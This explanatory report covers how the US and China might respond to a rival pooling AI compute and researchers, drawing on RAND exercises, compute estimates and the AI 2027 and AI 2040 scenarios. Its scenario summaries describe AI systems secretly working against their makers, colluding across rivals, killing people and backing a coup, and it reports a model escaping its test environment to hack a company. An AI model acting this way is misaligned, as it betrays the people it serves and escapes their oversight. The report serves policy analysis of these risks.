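# How Governments Would Respond to a Rival's Concentration of AI Compute and Research

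## What concentration means and what a rival can do about it

Building the most capable artificial intelligence takes a very large number of specialised chips and a fairly small number of people who know how to use them. A few countries hold most of both, and the United States and China, the two main rivals, treat access to the chips as a matter of national security. Analysts have asked what would happen if one side concentrated these resources much further. For example, how would a government respond to intelligence reports that its rival is moving most of its AI chips and best researchers into one project?

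*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American policy research organisation. People playing senior US officials learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months, and they advise on a response. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking work as well as people. Definitions vary, and the players' advice depended partly on which one they held. Players who expected a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from reaching AGI before the rival, wanted a more aggressive response. Others worried more about the technology's safety and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

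### Counting compute

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and training one takes many thousands of advanced chips.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of public estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

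The H100e measures training capacity better than inference capacity. Nvidia's H20, built for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls (legal limits on foreign access to specified technology), counts as only about 0.15 of an H100. Yet according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it is arguably more powerful than the H100 for running models. A country with many H20s is therefore better placed to serve AI to its own businesses than its H100e total suggests.

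Owning chips is also different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts those chips as the cloud companies'. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* separately estimates how much compute each developer uses, which is the figure a government worried about one rival developer would want.

### Three senses of concentration

"Concentration" can mean a country's share of world compute, the share of that country's compute held by one project, or the pooling of researchers and their methods, which chip counts don't measure.

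Suppose two countries, North and South, each own one million H100e, so their shares of world compute are equal. A single project in North uses half of the country's chips, or 500,000 H100e, while South's chips are split evenly among twenty companies, with 50,000 H100e each. A training run that takes North's project 100 days would take any one of South's companies 1,000 days, and by then the model would be well behind the frontier. South could close the gap without buying more chips by combining its companies' compute.

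The United States would gain less from such a merger than South would, because its biggest developers are already large. Berg and Ho estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025) that pooling American compute would multiply the largest project's share by four to five and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. The ratio will have changed since then. Berg and Ho also warn that extra chips do not immediately produce a better model, because developers have to work up to a very large run through smaller experiments, which take time.

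A large cluster (many chips wired together to work as one machine) can also be shared among many separate projects. In September 2026 China's industry ministry issued a plan calling for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more AI processors. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* describes one such scheme, by the cloud provider JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads. JD will train its own models there, but the partners will also offer the capacity to companies across many industries.

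Researchers are harder to count than chips, and gathering them has drawbacks that gathering chips does not. People in a single project can share methods that competing companies would keep from one another. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that tentatively opposes a merger, warns that it might bring more bureaucracy and less innovation, since there would be fewer independent attempts. Pooling chips could speed up a country's progress while pooling researchers slows it, and Forethought does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

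It also matters who concentrated the resources. Market concentration occurs when private investment gathers compute and researchers in a few firms, without a government decision. State consolidation occurs when a government deliberately pools firms, chips, data or researchers in one coordinated effort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a "Light-Touch" world, in which companies lead and the government mostly stays out, and a "US National Project", in which Washington takes charge of development and races to stay ahead, with softer forms of government involvement in between. The American build-up so far is largely market concentration. A high Chinese total would not by itself prove state consolidation, since Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips sold to Chinese companies and does not indicate government ownership.

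### Six responses

The table sets out the main things a government can do about a rival's build-up.

| Response | What the government does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Answers with a similar build-up of its own | Chips, electricity, money and researchers, and enough time to catch up |
| Acquisition | Gains the rival's technology by theft, copying, hiring or purchase | A way into the rival's projects or supply chain, and enough compute to use what it obtains |
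| Denial | Keeps chips, cloud access or model outputs from the rival | Control of something the rival cannot soon replace, and the means to police evasion |
| Sabotage | Damages the rival's project, or threatens to | Knowledge of what the rival is doing, a way to reach it, and readiness for retaliation |
| Bargaining | Seeks limits that both sides accept | A shared view that the limits are worth having, and a way to check compliance |
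| Diffusion strategy | Competes by spreading AI through the economy instead of by building the most capable model | Good enough models, and businesses and agencies able to put them to use |

A government can do several of these at once. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to keep its technology from aiding China's AI development, open diplomatic channels with Beijing, test in an exercise how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. Forethought thinks China might respond with a similar mixture if the United States merged its AGI projects. China might centralise its own projects, try harder to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and try to slow the Americans down, for example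 by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

A rival's options are limited by what each one requires. Acquiring chips takes an organisation able to do it, and China has one. Buckley and Barnes, in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*, report officials' accounts of a team that the Ministry of State Security set up to help Chinese firms acquire or smuggle chips. For sabotage to be an option, Barnett and Scher point out, security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let a rival state see in and interfere. If defences improved enough to stop cyberattacks, the rival could threaten sabotage only with missiles, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats as dangerously unstable.

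A diffusion strategy depends less on reach than on where a government thinks power comes from. CNAS holds that a state with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence at a reasonable cost. A government that accepts this can let a rival build the best model and instead compete on how widely its own economy uses AI, which is not an option for a government that expects the first AGI to settle the contest.

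### From build-up to response

A government's response to a rival's build-up depends on four things: whether the government notices, how it interprets the build-up, whether it has the means to act, and what it chooses to do. Anyone who forecasts a response makes assumptions about all four, knowingly or not.

A rival's buildup of chips is easier to detect than its new training methods, because chips leave more traces, including in company accounts and power use. But Epoch AI's estimates leave out smuggled chips, and weeks or months can pass between a chip's delivery and its first use. CNAS adds that AGI may not arrive as a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival. It recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

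A rival may not distinguish market concentration from state consolidation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats them together because the US military already buys from the leading AI companies, through awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and because a state's rivals may see private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's own. A government may also read the same programme in opposite ways. The Genesis Mission, an American government effort to apply AI to science, invites comparison with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but a commentary in China-US Focus rejects the comparison as a poor fit. Misreading can also contribute to a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

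A rival's resources are a harder limit on its response. South can match North by merging its companies, but a third country with 30,000 H100e in total has too little compute to do so, however alarmed its leaders are. It has to turn to acquisition, bargaining or diffusion.

The last step is choosing a response. The RAND exercise suggests that this choice depends heavily on how lasting a government thinks a first-mover advantage would be and how much time it thinks is left. Players who expected a large advantage wanted a response so fast that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. The forecast therefore also depends on how quickly a government can decide.

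### Scenarios, exercises and formal models

Most forecasts of how a government would respond come in one of three forms. They differ in who fills in the four steps.

A narrative scenario follows its writer's expectations about what governments notice, how they interpret it and what they choose to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, China has probably launched a formidable AGI effort, Americans perhaps discover that it has infiltrated their laboratories, and around 2026 or 2027 a frightened Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. Such a story can show whether a chain of events is coherent and help a doubtful reader find the link that seems weak, but it cannot show how likely the chain is. If a story has four steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening as written, given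 the ones before it, the whole story has a 24 per cent chance, which vivid detail tends to hide. Barnett and Scher call their own four scenarios illustrative and expect real events to combine elements of them.

In a crisis exercise, people playing roles make some of the decisions. RAND simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on national security, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. The designers decide what the players notice, and the players interpret it and recommend a course of action. The exercise produces a record of their reasoning, and Girven, writing about the RAND series, counts moments of hesitation among the data. A scenario lacks this evidence because it has no players to respond in their own words. But everyone in the exercise plays an American official, so it provides little evidence of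 how Beijing would respond.

Researchers disagree about how much more such evidence can show. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend games for studying rare events that leave little evidence, and prefer using them to explain players' behaviour rather than to predict outcomes. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, thinks a game that identifies the cause of a behaviour should also help predict it, at least if the designers repeat the game and change one thing at a time. RAND could do this by running the same crisis with a five-year deadline to learn how the twelve-month one affected its players. Tecott also acknowledges that players do not face the real stakes, that the adversary is hard to represent, and that the staff who decide the results of players' moves may steer the game. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?*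 (2016) denies that a wargame can prove a theory at all.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a formal model in which two countries simultaneously choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. They work out which choice is better for each country, given the value of being first and the shared danger of haste. The conclusion follows strictly from the assumptions, which makes it easy to see which ones matter. However, the model leaves out the first two steps. Both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks and benefits, so neither can misread the other, and companies simply follow their government's choice. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications, along with the restriction to two players.

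The choice of which actions countries can take is also an assumption. In their model, countries can only speed up or not, so it cannot predict theft or export controls. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage as an option, and in his simplest game both countries choose it even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Cooperation can become possible when he adds growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control of the technology.

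## AI 2027 and AI 2040: the rival pools, steals or agrees

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a month-by-month story about how a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI might go. The team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, discarding drafts and starting again until they had one they found plausible. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story has an invented American leader, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese one, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real companies.

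In AI 2027, China's leaders face a rival that holds most of the world's compute and uses its own AI to speed up its research. They pool their resources, steal a model and later ask for a treaty. In both endings, the treaty comes only after AI systems have taken over the negotiations.

### Pooling, then theft

By late 2025 OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100e spread over linked campuses, and it plans to at least double that in 2026. Its model Agent-1 speeds up its algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods rather than more chips, by 50 per cent. The company makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without the AI.

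In AI 2027, China commits fully to the AI race in mid-2026. It holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, made up of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software, but he commits after hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race.

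In AI 2027, China's leader orders the country's AI companies to share information. At first they share only ideas, because each is finishing its own work. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres, and within about a year the best researchers join a single collective led by DeepCent. The government sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a very large data centre and secure housing for researchers. The collective uses almost half of China's compute, and over 80 per cent of new chips go to the zone. The rest of the country's compute runs recommendation algorithms and other services, or is in clusters too small and scattered to help. Some Party members want to blockade or invade Taiwan.

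China still lags on algorithms after pooling its resources, so its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. OpenBrain's security is at the third of RAND's five levels, which protects it from leading criminal groups but not from a determined state. The agencies think they can succeed, though perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will detect the theft and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk being locked out.

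A rough calculation shows why China's leaders might wait to steal a later model. Agent-1 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50 per cent. Agent-2, which appears in January 2027, triples the pace of algorithmic progress, a gain of 200 per cent. If the leaders cared only about that gain, waiting would be better as long as the chance of a successful theft later was more than a quarter of the chance now. This ignores the months in which they could have been using Agent-1, and it assumes that they can judge the next model in advance, which they can in the story because they have spies inside OpenBrain.

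In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president's advisers from the technology industry argue that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for stricter security terms in the company's military contract, but they come too late. Chinese leaders order the theft of Agent-2's weights, which succeeds even though an AI system monitoring network traffic detects the transfer.

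The president then authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By now the zone holds 40 per cent of China's AI compute and has closed its external connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

### Two endings

In AI 2027, by August 2027 China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent and all American companies together have 70 per cent. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. China's doves propose another theft, and its hawks propose action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. China has an obvious interest in arms control, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. Washington tightens its export controls, asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres and considers giving OpenBrain its competitors' chips.

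The story splits in October, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using it.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. China falls three months behind, and the General Secretary, who now also fears that AI might escape human control, offers large concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop while they are winning, and he agrees. Both countries then hand AI more and more of their military planning. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace that serves their own interests, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone.

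In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a weaker model that its researchers can monitor, and loses its lead. To regain it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Another 20 per cent stays in other American hands because it is too scattered or too busy with critical work to move. This 2.5-fold gain for OpenBrain is well below the four- or fivefold gain that Berg and Ho estimated for a real American merger, because the fictional company starts with a larger share.

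In AI 2027, China's leaders respond to this American consolidation by asking for a mutual slowdown. They have seen OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent grow to five to one, fear that it will become permanent, and consider going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merged international project and an international regulator, but they reach no agreement because neither side wants to appear to give in or trusts the available checks on cheating. American cyberattacks, which had slowed DeepCent by about 25 per cent, slow it by 40 per cent a few months later. The American president chooses to press the advantage, and both countries start building robot factories. In July 2028 the Chinese AI, which is secretly disloyal to its makers, makes a deal with the American one, and in 2030 a coup backed by the AIs overthrows the Communist Party.

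The AI Futures Project concludes from the scenario that such a race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender. In both endings, China wants to bargain because it is behind, and the Americans can refuse because they are ahead.

### How large the pooled effort is

The scenario's figures can be used to check how much China gains by pooling. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the story, also counts compute in H100e. In its forecast, China has 3 million H100e in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year before. The additions are 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s (450,000 H100e), 2 million Huawei 910Cs (800,000) and about 1 million weaker, legally imported chips (250,000).

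If China's 3 million H100e is 12 per cent of the world's compute, the world has 25 million. The pooled effort has almost half of China's share, which is about 1.5 million H100e, or 6 per cent of the world total. The later chapters give enough numbers to repeat the calculation.

| Date in the story | China's total | What is counted | Amount | World total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
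| Mid-2026 | 3 million | Whole pooled effort | 1.5 million | 25 million | 6% |
| February 2027 | 5 million | Zone only | 2 million | 42–50 million | 4–5% |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million | Zone only | 5 million | 83 million | 6% |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million | Zone plus DeepCent's other sites | 6.2 million | 83 million | 7.5% |

The totals for 2027 follow from the zone's size and its share of Chinese compute. The world total for February also assumes a Chinese share of 10 to 12 per cent. The zone's growth fits the rule about new chips fairly well. China adds about 2 million H100e between mid-2026 and February 2027, and 80 to 90 per cent of that is 1.6 to 1.8 million, close to the zone's 2 million.

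The summary on the AI Futures Project's website gives a different figure for the zone, 10 per cent of world compute, which is similar to a single top American laboratory, and has all of China's new chips going there. In the full scenario the zone never gets that large. Ten per cent is the whole country's share in August 2027, and the simplest explanation is that the summary treats all Chinese compute as if it were in the zone. The main text makes this reading easier because it says that almost all of China's compute is now used for DeepCent, while a note puts 60 per cent in the zone and 15 per cent with DeepCent elsewhere. A reader who relies on the summary will overestimate the zone's compute by about two-thirds.

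The totals are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were in operation. If those stocks doubled every year, they would have reached 28 million and 23 million by mid-2026, and the scenario's 25 million lies between the two. OpenBrain's 2.5 million is close to what Google DeepMind probably used at the end of 2025, slightly under half of the roughly 5 million that Epoch AI attributes to Google. The scenario gives China 12 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China had 15 per cent of the computing power in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers and the United States about 75 per cent, though a dataset of large systems is only a rough guide to a country's share of all chips.

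### Would China's leaders believe in AGI?

The whole Chinese response depends on the General Secretary deciding in mid-2026 that AGI is worth a national effort. He changes his mind after hearing the hawks' warnings, but the story includes no specific event that convinces him.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a survey from April 2025, when AI 2027 was published, found no clear signal that Beijing had "woken up". It cites an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found no substantive proof that China was racing towards AGI, and a ChinaTalk debate that favoured the same view because private companies were leading development and officials cared mostly about practical uses.

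Kokotajlo did not claim in July 2026 that the awakening had happened on schedule. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thought that China's leaders probably did not take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and probably believed that time was on their side. A government that expects to win in the long run has little reason to merge its companies quickly. China's industry ministry called for very large clusters that September, but clusters shared by many companies are not the same as one secret project. In the interview, Kokotajlo still judged that events were going roughly as he had expected, and that China's leaders would eventually realise that American compute would keep them behind.

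The Chinese-language response to the scenario adds a little evidence. The survey covers nine items, mostly from the first few days after publication. Four of them left out the rivalry between the United States and China. One of these four was the only item to reach mainstream outlets, an article on Sina Finance and The Paper whose timeline no longer mentioned China. A video of an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, subtitled in Chinese, stopped before the section on the race with China. Personal bloggers wrote more freely. One described the Chinese consolidation and the theft but referred to China by a nickname, and another avoided trouble by calling the scenario science fiction.

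Readers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussed AI 2027 more openly, on a page with about 155,000 views. Many objected to what they saw as anti-Chinese bias, some suspected an attempt to influence American policy, and a few wanted China to be tougher towards the United States or take Taiwan. The scenario's website, which describes the fall of the Communist Party, remained accessible in China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests that heavier and more consistent censorship of such forecasts could indicate that the leadership has begun to treat AGI as a security priority. This is worth watching, but nine items can't show what the leadership thinks, and the cuts probably came from cautious writers and editors.

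### Would the companies merge, and would it help?

The scenario next assumes that Chinese companies can combine their research within a year. Half of the country's compute stays with its existing users at first, and companies that have already ordered chips keep some of them. The Chinese state has some of the powers needed to combine the rest. Dave Friedman, a newsletter writer and critic of the group's later work, thinks China is good at financing infrastructure, directing firms and allocating land and power.

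Directing firms is easier than getting good research out of them. AI 2027 says that DeepCent has to combine chips of different makes and lower average quality, which are harder to connect and need more complicated software. In the story, China overcomes most of these problems within about a month with the help of the stolen Agent-2. The benefit of the merger therefore depends partly on the theft, because without Agent-2 human engineers would have to make the mismatched chips work together. The scenario also gives little attention to the drawbacks of moving researchers into a guarded compound, where the bureaucracy and loss of independent attempts that Forethought associates with mergers could be severe.

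Pooling gives China more compute, but its effect on research is hard to isolate. DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks from six months in mid-2026 to two months in August 2027, but in that time China also steals Agent-2 and learns about the design of Agent-3 from its last spy. The two lags are also not directly comparable. By August, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic progress 25 times faster than people would, compared with ten times for China's, so two months of work at OpenBrain represents far more progress than it did a year earlier. Pooling keeps China in the race, but AI 2027 still puts DeepCent's speed at half of OpenBrain's, mainly because DeepCent lacks compute.

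Using a single site allows China to improve security quickly, which is why the first American cyberattacks fail, but it also gives an attacker one place to aim at. In the second ending, the Americans slow DeepCent by interfering with its chip supply, its electricity and the few people involved.

### Why does the theft work only once?

Many events in the story depend on how well companies can protect their models, which Dean (2025) forecasts separately in *Security Forecast*. Dean extends RAND's security levels to distinguish protecting model weights from protecting algorithmic secrets, such as training methods. Weights are a file of several terabytes, so stealing them takes time and a fast connection, but a training method may be simple enough for an employee to pass on in conversation.

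Bandwidth limits explain why China in AI 2027 gets one set of weights but a steady supply of ideas. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' high-bandwidth connections, so stealing Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. American intelligence expects to notice preparations for anything faster. OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, in about eight months, leaving little time for such a slow theft. This explanation depends on the scenario's very fast pace. If the same progress took five years, China would have time for several attempts, and OpenBrain would have time to build better defences.

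Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese AI progress depends on American progress in several ways, so the scenario's focus on one dramatic theft may be misplaced. Chinese developers can see which products succeed and copy the approach. They may benefit from leaks and from spies, who he assumes have penetrated all the leading American companies. They can also use distillation, training their own model on the outputs of an American one. If he is right, China can acquire much of what it needs without stealing any weights, and tighter security on the weights alone would change less than the scenario suggests.

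Distillation and leaks have limits too, since the follower has to wait for the leader to do something worth copying. Stolen weights need compute to run on. DeepCent has Agent-2 in early 2027 but far fewer chips to run copies of it on, and it falls behind again.

### AI 2040: an agreement instead of a race

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation and not a prediction. Its listed authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, contributed less this time and stayed off the list, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to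 2040.

The scenario compares this plan with other choices, which a column by the company Timewell lists as sabotaging China, giving up some of the American lead to work on safety, racing at full speed, or halting AI development indefinitely. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, reports two objections to an indefinite halt: it would probably collapse within a few years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that someone would secretly build superintelligence.

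Plan A begins with the United States and China declaring where their AI chips are. They stop training new models and adapt existing data centres so they can serve customers but can't do large training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes in new data centres where researchers' work is public, including how they train their models. Anyone could then see if a rival began using AI to improve AI dangerously fast. Over a year or two, other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join them in a body called the Consortium. Each country still regulates its own companies.

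The plan also has to keep a later collapse of the deal from being worse than having no deal. Countries would build many more chips during the slowdown, and if they then resumed racing, they would go faster than before. So the plan makes the new data centres easy for the rival to destroy. American chips could need regular codes from China to keep working, and Chinese chips could need codes from the United States. Alternatively, each country could put its new data centres where the other could seize them without attacking its home territory, such as American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, differs from deterring a rival by threatening sabotage because both sides agree to be vulnerable.

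### Why China would join

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China might come to want such a deal for either of two reasons. Its leaders could start to take loss of control seriously, perhaps after more incidents like one earlier that year, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Or they could conclude that they were not going to catch up, and prefer a shared slowdown to a period in which only the United States had superintelligence. The second reason does not depend on the two governments agreeing about whether AI is dangerous in itself.

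The terms are generous to China, the side that is behind, which would get access to American research methods and time for its companies to approach the frontier. Kokotajlo considers the research a smaller concession than it looks, since China is probably obtaining much of it already. He suspects the United States would be harder to persuade than China, because the country in the lead tends to think its situation is fine.

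Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably made the agreement less likely, mainly by leading to smuggling. If chips enter China secretly, the Chinese government may not know where they all are, so it couldn't prove to Washington that it had declared everything even if it wanted to. In *AI 2027*, smuggled chips make up 30 per cent of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026, which would be a large amount to account for. Kokotajlo favours either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

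His evidence that a deal is possible comes partly from about 100 war games the group has run with various participants. Players fairly often reached a radical agreement to shut down data centres, though not in most games, and usually too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had already escaped control. These results suggest that people can change their position quickly when a crisis makes the danger obvious. They are weaker evidence about how China would act, because someone playing the Chinese leadership does not have to protect the Party's hold on power.

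### Understanding the danger and still refusing

The newsletter writer Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control. An international consortium would expose sensitive research, limit military development and weaken the Party's authority. The Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, so joining could look more dangerous to it than falling behind. Friedman therefore disagrees with the scenario's supporting material, which suggests that the Party does not yet appreciate the importance of AGI and will change its position when it does.

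Friedman also sees a problem with the bargain itself. If Beijing insisted on ending up within three months of the frontier and Washington insisted on China staying at least a year behind, no deal would satisfy both. Better inspections would not help, because they only show whether the parties are keeping to terms they have accepted. In his view, Plan A makes the agreement attractive to China by offering the concessions that Washington would be least likely to make.

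Kokotajlo's case depends on the alternative to a deal being bad enough to change those minimum terms. He gave 80,000 Hours three separate reasons to want an agreement: people could lose control of AI, a few people could use it to seize power, and the race could lead to a world war. A government that strongly believed in any one of these dangers might accept a smaller advantage. Washington, for example, might agree to a three-month lead that it would otherwise reject.

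Friedman and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how governments weigh a shared danger against a loss of relative power. Friedman has the better account of how the Party has treated self-reliance so far, but his argument doesn't show that this preference for self-reliance would survive real fear. Kokotajlo's example, the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union after Hitler's invasion, shows that rivals can reverse themselves quickly. But that alliance formed after an enemy army had attacked, and the danger from AI may not be as obvious until it is too late to act, as happened in most of the war games that reached a shutdown.

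### Can the deal be carried out?

Even willing governments might be unable to keep their side of the agreement. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths. In the plan, the American president quickly reorganises private laboratories and data centres, although Congress, the courts and the states all have some control over them. The Chinese government opens itself to independent audits, which its system is poorly suited to. The same objection applies to the American consolidation in *AI 2027*, where the president succeeds only because the companies' leaders cooperate. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that taking the chips against the leaders' will would be a political and legal nightmare.

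Verification is also disputed. Friedman notes that the plan aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although many of the necessary systems do not exist. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the simplest method needs no new technology, because inspectors could visit the data centres and confirm that the chips are off. This would be very expensive, since the chips would stop serving customers, and he would rather have monitoring equipment ready beforehand.

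Kokotajlo also thinks people worry too much about small secret projects. If a hidden group with 1 per cent of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, then today's leading companies, with far more compute, could do it in months, and the present race would be even more dangerous than the deal. This is a good argument against citing secret projects as a reason to keep racing. It is less reassuring the longer the agreement lasts, and he accepts that a covert project could achieve a great deal over several decades.

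The agreement is vague about what happens when its members disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario has no procedure for settling a dispute before the two countries start destroying each other's data centres. In the discussion of that essay, one participant doubted that China would accept a Consortium in which several democracies could outvote it. Kokotajlo concedes that governments would at first argue, bargain and threaten case by case, but hopes that a more formal process would develop. Friedman worries that the vulnerable data centres would make such arguments more dangerous, because each side might feel pressure to strike first during a false alarm, before it lost the ability to respond.

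The plan's authors do not expect it to happen. According to Friedman, individual authors put its chances at between 3 and 15 per cent, and they estimate a 48 per cent chance that an agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman would prefer to begin with narrower measures, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of declared civilian data centres and some relief from export controls in return for compliance.

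Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has also moved towards a smaller first step. He told 80,000 Hours that the scenario might have been better if it had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. One possible rule would require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China might catch up a little, but he expects its developers would slow down too, because they learn so much from American ones.

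## RAND's futures and crisis exercises: the United States faces a Chinese AGI programme

The AI Futures Project tells one long story in each of its scenarios. RAND's researchers have studied the same rivalry by writing eight short futures that describe how power might settle after AGI, and by running crisis exercises in which American officials and analysts face a sudden development in AI and advise the president.

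### Eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) classify the futures by centralisation (whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely) and by outcome. The possible outcomes are that AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops.

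| | Strengthens the United States | Strengthens its adversaries | Weakens both | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Centralisation here refers to the number of leaders in the world, not to how a country organises its own effort. If the United States and China each consolidated all their laboratories into a state project and neither led the other, their race would still count as decentralised on this grid.

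Pavel and colleagues chose futures for the size of their consequences, not their likelihood, so the grid does not imply a one-in-eight chance of war. They tested and revised the futures through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They also warn that the axes affect each other. Cheaper training would let more countries and companies compete, while strict export controls would let fewer compete.

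### What the trailing country can do

In the New '90s scenario, named after the decade when the United States had no equal, American companies reach AGI in close partnership with the government. AGI finds weaknesses in software more easily than it fixes them, which favours attackers, so Washington takes direct control of development instead of letting it spread. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. Possible reasons for this lead include export controls that keep China short of compute and security strict enough to prevent theft.

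China has no effective response in this future because Pavel and colleagues assume that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it. The story does not cover what China does during the year or more in which its leaders can see themselves falling behind. In *AI 2027*, a three-month gap is enough to make China's leaders offer large concessions.

Mushroom Cloud Computing starts from a similar American lead. Chinese leaders see the lead growing, cannot buy the chips they need, and fear that China's decline will be permanent and will weaken their hold on power. They might then use force, perhaps to take control of Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which followed American economic sanctions. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, both of which could restrain it.

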